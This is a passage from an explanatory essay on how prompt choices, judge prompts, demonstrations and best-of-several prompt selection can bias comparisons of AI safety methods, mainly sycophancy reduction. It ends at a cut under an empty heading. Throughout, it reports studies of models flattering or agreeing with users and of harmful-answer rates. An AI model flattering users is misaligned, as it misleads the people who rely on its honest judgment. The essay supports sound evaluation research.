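# Researcher degrees of freedom in prompt construction when comparing AI safety methods

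## What is compared, and where prompt choices enter

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Researchers have proposed many methods for making such models safer, for instance less likely to deceive or flatter. To test a method, they collect one set of answers from the model with the new method and another with a simpler alternative, then score both. Almost every step of such an experiment includes text that someone wrote, revised and chose from several drafts. Models respond to wording, so these choices affect the scores. A method can score higher because it works, or because its developers spent far more time on its prompts than on those for the alternative.

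An experiment that compares AI safety methods measures each method only as part of a *condition*, which is one arm of the comparison and consists of the method together with every prompt and setting used to run it. The *baseline* is the condition against which researchers compare the method they propose. The evidence for a claim about methods, such as "Self-critique beats a plain instruction", is always a result about two conditions, and most of the difficulty is in inferring the claim from that result.

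Some methods consist only of a prompt. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to turn a user's assertion into a question and then answer the question. Their baseline was also a prompt, which told the model to answer "without being sycophantic".

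Other methods are procedures that need prompts to run. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge, human or machine, picks the winner, so someone has to write instructions for the debaters and the judge. In self-critique, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a new one. That description leaves open how to word the prompt for each stage.

Other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which alters its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy this way in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Neither technique depends on a carefully written prompt, but a prompt is the obvious simple alternative to compare them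 with. *Beacon* (2025) tests activation steering alongside instructions that the researchers tailored to each model after studying which sycophantic answers it had preferred. A stock instruction would probably have been easier to outperform than these tailored ones.

### One comparison, taken apart

Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks instead of giving honest criticism. The baseline is a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. The proposed method is self-critique, in which the model drafts an answer, looks for places where the draft panders to the user, and rewrites it. A second model grades the answers.

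The team will need a *judge prompt*, the instructions for a model that grades answers or decides between them. It may also want *demonstrations*, worked examples in the prompt that show the model what kind of answer the team is after. Before any number exists, it has to settle all of this:

| Where words enter | A choice the team faces | Condition it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Does the user ask, hint or insist? | Both |
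| System prompt | "Helpful assistant", "blunt adviser", or nothing? | Both |
| Task description | How long an answer? Must it contain a verdict? | Both |
| Demonstrations | How many, and who writes them? | Either or both |
| The plain instruction | One sentence, or a paragraph that defines sycophancy? | Baseline |
| Critique and rewriting steps | What should the model look for? How many rounds? | Self-critique |
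| Judge prompt | Does flattery count, or only agreement? | Both |
| Answer extraction | Which part of the output is "the answer"? | Both |

The wording of test questions can affect a comparison even when both conditions face the same ones. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) wrote each test situation in eight versions, including a neutral one and others in which the user sounded confident, hedged, asked for validation, reported that friends agreed, or was in distress. Pleas for validation and signs of distress often made models more sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question and a good deal when the user asserted the same content. A team that phrased its test items as questions would therefore find almost no sycophancy to reduce in either condition, and would report no difference. A test set of assertions would most favor a method that works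 by turning assertions into questions. Dubois and colleagues state that they evaluated their rewriting method on assertions only.

The judge prompt determines what the experiment measures. Dubois and colleagues had two grader models rate five traits, including flattery and excessive agreement, from 0 to 3 each, and summed the ratings. For open-ended advice, Huang and colleagues had their grader give a single yes or no on whether the reply endorsed the user's framing, and its verdicts matched hand labels on 86.4 percent of 500 replies. If self-critique removed the compliments from an answer but left the agreement, the answer would improve on the summed scale but not on the yes-or-no one.

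Answer extraction can affect the comparison because a self-critique run produces a draft, a critique and a final version, while the baseline produces one answer. If the judge sees everything, a sycophantic draft may count against the method, or the visible critique may count in its favour. An extraction rule applied to both conditions can therefore change the results of only one. Retries raise a similar problem. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) mentions a study that resampled a model until it produced a number; a team that did this would give extra attempts to whichever condition broke the format more often.

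The two sides can differ most in the rows that belong to one condition. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) ran a comparison very like the imaginary one and printed both prompts. They gave models contested yes-or-no questions with the user's opinion attached and measured how far the opinion moved the answers. In the baseline, the model was told not to be sycophantic and had to reply with a single token, a word or part of one. The method's prompt kept that instruction and added ten demonstrations and a five-step chain of reasoning, in which the model considers, among other things, what it would answer if the user had leaned the other way. With the method, the effect of the user's opinion fell close to zero in most models, while the baseline helped some models and made others worse.

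Bhalla and Gligorić credit the counterfactual step for the drop in sycophancy. They may be right, but the method's condition also had ten examples and room to think before answering, and the baseline had neither. Sycophancy still fell in most models when they reused the debate examples on moral dilemmas and on choices between two answers, so topic-specific coaching is an unlikely explanation. The drop could still come from examples and reasoning in general rather than the counterfactual idea. Adding a condition with ten demonstrations of ordinary step-by-step reasoning would have tested this.

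Dubois and colleagues kept their prompts much closer together. Each prompt has the same three numbered steps, in which the model takes the user's input, repeats it in quotation marks and answers in 150 to 200 words. In the method's condition, the model repeats the input as a question. In the baseline, it repeats the input unchanged, and the prompt adds the words "without being sycophantic". The question version still performed better, and the numbering and repetition don't obviously explain the gap because both conditions include them.

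### Latitude without dishonesty

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions about collecting and analysing data that researchers seldom make beforehand. Applied to prompts, the term means the defensible choices that a study leaves open and that can change its result, whether or not anyone exploits them on purpose.

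To show what such freedom can do, Simmons and colleagues set out to support a false claim with real data and a legitimate test. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = .040). They also simulated studies with no true effect, in which a researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, control for gender or not, and drop one of three conditions. The simulated researcher reached p < .05 in 60.7 percent of studies, compared with the nominal 5 percent. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a result, rather than malice.

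Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, took the point further. A researcher who fixes the analysis in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data, *T* is the test and φ is all the choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. One who fishes tries many versions and reports the best, *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)). Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run a single analysis but let the data influence their choices, which gives *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). With other data they would have chosen another, equally reasonable analysis, and a p-value depends on what they would have done in that case too. One of the paper's examples is a study of men's arm size and political attitudes, in which the researchers dropped two unreliable questionnaire items from the American sample, after which the effect became significant. Dropping unreliable items is sensible, but the researchers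 might not have looked for them if the effect had already been significant.

The imaginary team can do the same with prompts. It reads thirty self-critique transcripts, notices the model defending its draft instead of criticising it, and adds a line to the prompt to stop that. This single edit is reasonable, but if the team had noticed a problem in the baseline first, it might have edited the baseline instead. The comparison is therefore biased toward whichever condition the team examined more closely, even though nobody tried fifty prompts and kept the best one.

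Dropping a questionnaire item in a psychology study changes only the analysis, whereas editing a prompt changes the condition being tested. Self-critique with the extra line may therefore be better even on questions nobody has looked at yet. When one condition gets more prompt work than another, some of its apparent gain is luck on the particular questions the team read, and the rest is real improvement that the other condition had less chance to receive. Testing on new questions will expose the luck but can't remove the advantage from unequal work, so it is only a partial remedy. Gelman and Loken allow that their problem shrinks when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Those conditions reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct for unequal prompt work.

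### The idea reaches language models

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use the term "prompt-hacking" for tweaking prompts until a model gives the desired output, by analogy with "p-hacking", which is tuning an analysis until its p-value looks significant. They also coin the term PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Their opinion paper reports no measurements. It is about researchers who use language models to analyse data, and it mainly advises them not to in most cases. Researchers comparing safety methods cannot follow that advice, because the model is what they are studying. They can also tweak prompts to get a desired result, but in their case the result is a gap between two conditions. A researcher can widen that gap by polishing the method's prompt or by leaving the baseline's prompt unpolished.

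*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) catalogues open choices in experiments where language models are the subjects, from prompt wording to retries and parsing. Its most useful observation is that researchers can try another version of a prompt in seconds, for pennies, and need not mention it in the published paper, whereas another version of a human experiment takes weeks and enough money to limit how many they try. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) does similar work for benchmark scores, where the temptation is to seek a record score rather than a p-value below .05. It lists more than forty practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a reported result.

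It is harder to say how often unequal prompt work happens. For *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers assessing each paper. They found a pitfall called prompt sensitivity in 23 papers (31.9 percent): it was present throughout in 13, partly present in five, and likely but without explicit evidence in five. Only five of the 23 papers discussed it.

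A paper counted toward this third if it used one fixed prompt for all models and experiments, or a prompt too vague for the task. The definition did not consider whether the proposed method had received more prompt work than its baseline. The category can therefore include a study with identical prompts throughout, which many people would call scrupulously fair, and miss one that refined the prompts for only one method. The review shows that careless prompting was common in security research, but it does not measure how often one method received more prompt work than another.

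### What "better" can mean

Suppose the imaginary team reports that self-critique did better. Write *S*(*p*) for the true rate of sycophantic answers under self-critique with prompts *p*, and *B*(*q*) for the rate under the plain instruction with wording *q*. Lower is better. The report could mean any of these:

- This prompt beat that one: *S*(*p*) < *B*(*q*) for the one pair that the team ran.
- The method wins at its best: the lowest *S*(*p*) over all reasonable prompts is below the lowest *B*(*q*).
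- The method wins with typical prompts: the average of *S*(*p*) is below the average of *B*(*q*).

Comparing two methods by their best prompts can favor a different method than comparing them by their averages across prompts. In an invented example where lower rates are better, five wordings of the plain instruction give rates of 12, 30, 32, 34 and 37 percent, and five versions of the self-critique prompts give 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25 percent. The plain instruction has the lower best rate (12 percent against 15), but self-critique has the lower average (20 percent against 29). A team that picked one prompt per side at random would find self-critique better in 20 of the 25 possible pairings. The other five all involve the 12 percent wording of the plain instruction.

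Such reversals occur in practice. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran language models on many paraphrases of the same task instructions. On LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, LLaMA-family models matched T5-family models when each had its best instruction, but did worse when scores were averaged across instructions. The study compared models rather than safety methods, but the same reasoning applies. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on how the results will be used. A company that will tune and deploy a single prompt cares about the best case, while someone recommending self-critique to people who will write their own prompts should care about the typical case.

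Both "best" and "typical" are hard to define. Nobody can search all prompts, so "best" means the best that someone found, which depends on how hard they looked, and part of the winning score will be luck. *Validating LLMs in social science* points out that testing several prompts identifies only the best of a limited, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. "Typical" depends on a decision about whose prompts count as reasonable. The result for a single pair of prompts is the easiest to obtain and the least informative about the methods, but it is exactly what someone needs if they will use those two prompts unchanged.

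### Shared prompts and one-sided prompts

Suppose the team rewords a prompt, which changes the baseline's score by *u* and the self-critique score by *v*. The gap between them then changes by *v* − *u*. If both conditions share the prompt and their scores shift equally, the gap stays the same, but the estimate of how sycophantic the model is in absolute terms changes. If only one condition uses the prompt, the other condition's score stays the same, so the gap changes by the full size of the shift.

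The choice of grader was close to harmless in the study by Dubois and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher sycophancy ratings than GPT-5 for the same answers under the same rubric, but both graders scored every condition, and the difference between them did not change the direction of the results. The wording of a plain instruction can matter much more. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried several wordings on GPT-4.1 in disputes where one party was the user. Under most of them the model still favoured the user, but under "don't be sycophantic" it turned significantly against the user. Teams that used different wordings as their baselines would therefore be comparing their methods with rather different behaviour.

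Many prompts are shared by both conditions but affect one more than the other. For example, a 150-word limit suits a single answer but is tight for a draft, a critique and a rewrite that must all fit into one reply. A judge prompt that rewards reconsidering an answer will favour self-critique if the judge can see the critique. The team can check for such effects by running both conditions under two versions of the shared prompt and measuring whether the gap between their scores changes. If it changes by more than chance would explain, the shared wording may be one cause of the result.

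## Measuring how far prompts alone move the result

Before the imaginary team compares self-critique with a plain instruction, it can measure how much wording changes the scores within each condition. It writes several reasonable prompts for each condition and runs them all on the same test items. Suppose ten wordings of the plain instruction score between 70 and 90 percent. If self-critique then won by 6 points with one prompt on each side, wording could easily explain the win. Wording would be a poor explanation if all ten scores were within a point of each other.

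The pilot has to estimate the *prompt spread*, the standard deviation of a condition's true score across reasonable prompts for it. A prompt's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of test items. The team has only a few hundred items, so measured scores also vary by chance, and the pilot has to separate that variation from the prompt spread.

### Running the pilot

From here on, the score is the share of answers free of sycophancy, so higher is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of random error in a score. The test items are a sample, and another sample would have been easier or harder. The model may also answer the same item differently on a second run. When a grader marks one answer per item as right or wrong, the combined standard error of a score *p* on *N* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a score of 80 percent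 on 200 items, this is 2.8 percentage points.

If each prompt had its own 200 items, the team could take the variance of the prompts' scores and subtract 2.8². Giving every prompt the same items works better. A hard item then pulls all the prompts down together, and its difficulty drops out when the team compares one prompt with another. Some noise remains, because some items happen to suit some prompts and because answers vary from run to run. The team can estimate it as follows:

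1. Make a table with a row for each of the *N* items and a column for each of the *K* prompts, and enter 1 or 0 for each answer.
2. Average each column to get the prompts' scores, and compute the variance of those *K* scores. Call it *V*.
3. From each entry subtract its row average and its column average, then add the overall average. Square these leftovers, sum them and divide by (*N* − 1)(*K* − 1). Call the result *R*.
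4. The squared prompt spread is *V* − *R*/*N*.

Suppose the scores of ten prompts on 200 items have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so *V* is about 20. The leftover variance *R* is 0.08 per answer, which gives noise of 2.0 points over 200 items, or 4 when squared. The prompt spread is then √(20 − 4) = 4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the spread is too small for the pilot to detect.

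Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between prompts. If true scores are normally distributed across prompts, and ignoring item noise, an estimated standard deviation of 4 points from ten prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 7.3. With twenty prompts, the interval narrows to between 3.0 and 5.8. Adding test items instead of prompts would not narrow it, because the calculation already ignores item noise.

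Ordinary error bars leave out the variation between prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models, each with five prompts, score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. An interval based on one judge and one prompt should contain the average over all judges and prompts 95 percent of the time. With 2,000 matches it did so only 78 percent of the time, which was worse than with 100, because more matches narrow the interval around the score of that particular judge and prompt.

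The team can also use the pilot to estimate how much a comparison with one prompt per side would vary by chance. If two methods are equally good and each has a prompt spread of 4 points, the gap between two randomly chosen prompts, one per method, has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points. About one such comparison in twenty would show a gap of more than 11 points, even with unlimited test items and no selective choice of prompts.

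When both conditions share a prompt, such as the judge prompt, the team should compute the gap between the conditions under each version of the prompt and take the standard deviation of those gaps.

### Which prompts count as reasonable

The estimate depends on which prompts go into the pilot. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task or rubric, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. An example from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, shows why. Accuracy under four prompts ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent, and prompts accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving one. Counting those responses as wrong raises the prompts' share of the variance to 70 percent.

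*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten clear ones that stated the task and the allowed answers. For one LLaMA-3.1 model on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy was 14.4 points with the minimal prompts and 0.6 with the clear ones. On a news-classification test, however, the clear prompts lowered accuracy and increased the variation.

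The team could reasonably exclude prompts that nobody would use. A bare "don't be sycophantic" is rather underspecified, but people do use it as a baseline. It would be best to write down the rule for admitting prompts before seeing any scores, since dropping a prompt because it scored badly is a form of selection.

The people who designed the method may also write prompts that all resemble each other. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had three language models each write 15 prompts per task, checked by hand that the prompts made sense, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 40 per task. The team could do the same for both conditions, giving the models the same description of the goal.

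### How far scores move in practice

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in well-known tests without changing the right answers. They added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks or personas, or paraphrased the question. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Any swap counts toward that figure, even between models with nearly equal scores. The researchers also ran each test only once, so they could not separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs.

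Much of the drop in scores came from changes that no careful researcher would make to a prompt. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. The worst paraphrase reduced the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points, but GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

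Romanou and colleagues also report that such changes can account for up to half of the variance in performance, but this figure describes single items. Two prompts can both score 80 percent on 200 items even if 20 items go from right to wrong between them and another 20 go from wrong to right. A fifth of the items then change while the average stays the same. The sensitivity score of Huang and colleagues also describes single items, because it measures how often pairs of prompt versions lead to different sycophancy labels on the same item. A comparison of methods usually depends on averages, so neither figure can substitute for the prompt spread.

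Several recent models were steady under paraphrase. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model rewrote 285 questions about which of two problems to deal with first, and two other models filtered out rewrites that changed the meaning. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift on the remaining 262 questions. However, each question had its own rewrite, as in *Brittlebench*, so an unlucky phrase in one could cancel a lucky phrase in another. Rewording an instruction that precedes every question affects them all, so its effect can't cancel in this way. Both studies may therefore understate that effect.

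Changing what the instruction asks for still has a large effect on current models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy. Telling the model to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, and each model's interval lay entirely below its interval under the baseline prompt. Reruns changed the rates by only 3 to 5 points. Whether the baseline's system prompt mentions accuracy probably matters more than how it phrases the request.

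*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the pilot described above. In this study, users pressed a wrong answer on models that reason about images, in five ways: a bare statement, a belief, a confident conviction, an appeal to authority and a claim that others agree. The researchers then wrote three more paraphrases of each and reran part of the test. Measured in log-odds, the spread between the five kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. The bare statement still caused the most sycophancy, but the exact order of the weaker kinds changed with the wording. A comparison of safety methods with a similar ratio could identify a clear winner without settling the order of the runners-up.

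Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests by different training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In one experiment, the researchers sent the models 520 disguised harmful requests, with and without a short system prompt asking for caution. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to harmful answers.

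| Model | Training method | With caution prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RLHF | 22.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 | RLHF | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-Anthropic | DPO | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Mistral-CAI | SFT | 84.8 | 84.0 |

The very large gap between the two Zephyr models hardly depends on the system prompt, but the prompt does change which of the two DPO models looks safer. Mistral-Anthropic looks safer with the caution prompt, and Zephyr looks safer without it. Differences of a point or two are noise, since the same Llama 2 set-up gave 22.1, 23.1 and 24.2 percent in different comparisons. These are small, old models, and removing a system prompt removes its content as well as its wording. Still, someone comparing training methods would have to decide whether to include such a prompt, and could defend either choice.

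### Judge prompts

The wording of a judge prompt can move safety scores even further. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers under 12 judge prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

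Depending on the judge prompt, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2 to 5.2 percent. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.7 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek V3 had the higher rate under every prompt, but the gap between the models varied from 10.1 to 32.3 points. The choice of judge prompt can therefore change the apparent size of an improvement threefold, even when both sides of the comparison are judged with the same prompt.

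The rankings varied less than the scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged 0.89 across pairs of judge prompts. Six models form 15 pairs, so switching from one judge prompt to another typically reversed the order of one pair of models or none. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe under all 12 prompts. Most of the reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

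Those two models also show why a team should look at gaps between models as well as scores. Zhang found that surface wording affected scores more than verdict format (claim-by-claim or overall) did, but verdict format had more effect on the gap between these two models. Sonnet's harmful rate was 2.1 to 7.2 points lower than the other model's under all six claim-by-claim prompts. Under the six overall-verdict prompts, it ranged from 1.2 points lower to 1.8 points higher. There were no human labels to show which judge prompt was right.

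Most of the movement came from the 100 copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across prompts. No other category moved by more than 5.4. This may explain why Messing found a quite different result on AILuminate, another safety test, where most answers were unambiguously safe. There the wording of the judge prompt alone contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance, the choice of judge model contributed 43.8 percent, and wordings that affected some judges differently from others contributed a further 12.4 percent. Sycophancy has many borderline cases, so the imaginary team should probably expect movement closer to that of the copyright requests. It can check this by running its pilot answers through several judge prompts, which requires no new answers from the tested model.

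### How much of the sensitivity is bad scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that others attribute to models. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates and compared two scoring methods. The traditional method used fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. In the alternative, a judge model decided whether the tested model's written answer matched the correct one.

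On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the change of scoring cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to half a point. It also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. Human grading supported the judge. Annotators graded answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates, and for 73 percent of the questions they gave the same verdict every time. Fixed rules that were good enough also gave stable results. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge.

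Some instability remained on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Human annotators found the same verdict under all templates for 52 percent of the questions.

This is strong evidence that a poor scorer can create most of the apparent prompt effect when a question has a known answer. It is weaker evidence about safety tests, which often have no reference answer, so the judge has to decide what counts as harmful or sycophantic. In Zhang's experiment, that decision depended heavily on wording. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by replacing it with another model and got nearly the same results, but matching an answer to a key is much easier than judging harm or sycophancy. The *Brittlebench* results show that surface changes move scores on standard tests. Since the multiple-choice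 tests asked for an answer letter, some of those losses may reflect formatting errors rather than a lack of knowledge.

A scoring artefact can still spoil a comparison, but it needs a different fix. In the pilot, the team should read the answers whose verdicts changed between prompts. If the content of the answers is the same, the team should fix the scorer and estimate the prompt spread again. If the model really agreed with the user under one prompt and disagreed under the other, a better scorer will not remove the spread.

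### What a team gains by picking its best prompt

Variation in scores across prompts becomes a larger problem when one side of a comparison can choose among its prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen simulated this with six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. When they gave bge-large its best prompt on each of 11 tasks and left the other models on their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When they gave the favoured model its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first. They describe this second setup as an upper bound on the effect of favourable selection. They chose the best prompts using the same scores that determined the ranking, so part of the rise may have been luck.

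A little algebra shows how large a part to expect. Suppose a team makes *k* independent attempts at a prompt for one condition. Each prompt's true score is the condition's average plus a prompt effect, with standard deviation *s*, the prompt spread. The observed score also includes item noise, with standard deviation *e*. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), and on average the best of them exceeds the condition's average by

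*c*(*k*) × √(*s*² + *e*²).

Here *c*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 attempts and 1.87 for 20.

The best observed score usually belongs to a prompt that is better than average and was also lucky with the test items. When both parts follow normal distributions, the expected share that belongs to the prompt itself is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). The advantage that survives on fresh items is therefore

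*c*(*k*) × *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²),

and the rest, *c*(*k*) × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²), disappears. This disappearing part is the *winner's curse*: the luck in the best observed score.

Suppose self-critique and a baseline are equally good methods, each with an average score of 80 percent and a prompt spread of 4 points. A team tests them on 200 items, so *e* is 2.8. It tries 20 prompts for self-critique and keeps the best, but writes only one for the baseline. On average, self-critique will appear to win by 9.1 points. Luck with the test items accounts for 3.0 of those points, and the other 6.1 would remain if the team retested the same prompts on new items.

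Testing the two chosen prompts on clean items removes only the 3.0 points. The other 6.1 points are a real difference between the two prompts, but they aren't evidence of a difference between the methods, because the baseline would be expected to gain the same 6.1 points if given 20 attempts.

The balance between luck and real improvement depends on the spread and the size of the test set. In each of these cases the methods are equally good and the baseline gets one attempt:

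| Attempts | Prompt spread | Test items | Apparent gap | Survives on fresh items | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | 200 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4 points | 200 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4 points | 2,000 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1 point | 200 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

A test set ten times as large nearly eliminates the luck, but the advantage that remains grows from 6.1 points to 7.3 because the team can identify its best prompt more reliably. When the prompt spread is only 1 point, luck accounts for nearly the whole gap, and a clean test set solves most of the problem. The main practical reason to run the pilot first is to find out how large the prompt spread is.

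#### Shared items and other complications

The calculation treats item noise as independent for each attempt, as if every prompt had its own test items. Normally all the prompts are tested on the same items, so item difficulty raises or lowers their scores together. It therefore cannot make one prompt look better than another, and it cancels from the gap if the baseline uses those items too. Only the leftover noise from step 3 of the pilot affects the selection. In the earlier example, that was 2.0 points instead of 2.8. With 2.0 in the formula, the apparent gap is 8.4 points, of which 6.7 survive and 1.7 are luck. Sharing items therefore reduces the winner's curse and, like a larger test set, slightly increases the advantage of the side with more attempts.

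The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so an outstanding prompt can add less to a condition that already does well. A few terrible prompts can also inflate the standard deviation without improving the best ones, as MMLU's missing answer format did. In that case the team can skip the formula for the apparent gap and work directly from the pilot scores. It can repeatedly draw *k* of them at random, record the highest score in each draw, and compare the average of those highest scores with the average of all the pilot scores.

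Attempts are rarely independent either. Twenty small edits of one sentence cover less variation than 20 separately written prompts, so they gain less. Revising a prompt after reading its failures can gain more than random attempts would, and reusing the same items over many rounds lets chance results from earlier rounds influence later prompts. The 9.1 points are therefore best treated as an indication of scale.

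The two conditions may also have different spreads, and self-critique's might well be wider because it has more text to vary than a plain instruction. If its spread were 6 points and the baseline's 3, with equal averages and 20 attempts per method on 200 items, the surviving gains would be about 10.1 and 4.1 points. Self-critique would then keep a 6-point lead after equal numbers of attempts, even though the two methods would tie with typical prompts.

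#### Selection in real searches

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reporting the best score after an automatic prompt search. It tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Depending on the subject and the search program, the best score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value in SIREN, the reporting method the paper proposes. That reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, with nearly equal weights at the settings used. The gap is therefore closer to the whole advantage of choosing the best-scoring prompt than to the part due to luck. It is smaller than the 9.1 points in the invented example, as one would expect if the shortlisted prompts had similar scores.

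Messing applied the same best-of-*k* formula to Chatbot Arena, where a developer had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 and published only the top scorer. On the 4,676 matches, picking the best of 27 would raise a model's rating by an expected 45 points with human voters and 56 points with a single judge model using a single prompt. Messing projects that with many more votes, about 3,500 per model, the advantage would shrink to 10 points for human voting but only to 41 for the single judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce it to 7.

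## Choosing the demonstrations

Demonstrations leave a lot of room for selection. A pool of 40 worked examples yields 9,880 sets of three, and each set has six possible orders. That makes almost 60,000 prompts with identical instructions, and a team could defend most of them. Demonstrations also give one condition information that the other may lack.

### What a demonstration carries besides the task

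Demonstrations show a model where to put its answer, how long its response should be, what tone to take and how often each answer is the correct one. Any of these cues can raise a method's score even if the method is no better.

Demonstrations can seem to improve a model's accuracy just by changing the format of its answers. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models on school mathematics problems with and without demonstrations, which were worked solutions included in the prompt. Common scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer inside a command that draws a box around it, and the software misjudged some of these answers. The demonstrations ended with "So the answer is" and a number, a format the software could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring,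 eight demonstrations did no better than none in most of the recent models, although they still helped older ones such as LLaMA2-7B.

The mix of answers in the demonstrations can affect how often a model gives each one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this with a judge model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The judge saw the same answers each time, and only the balance of Yes and No in its demonstrations changed. A skew towards Yes raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one test and 15.6 on another, without improving the judge's agreement with humans. A skew towards No didn't raise it, though the experiment included only one No-skewed set of demonstrations per test. Both conditions in a comparison usually share a judge, but a lenient judge can still hide a real difference between them because it raises the score more for the condition with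 more bad answers.

If every demonstration in the self-critique prompt shows a model correcting a user's wrong opinion, the model being tested may learn to disagree with everybody. If the users in the test questions are all wrong too, the model will seem to have stopped being sycophantic.

Even correct demonstrations can teach a shortcut. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten correctly answered examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. In the test question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, and many larger models judged the bet by its outcome. If the test questions had followed the same pattern as the demonstrations, a model using this shortcut would have answered them all correctly.

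### Which examples, how many and in what order

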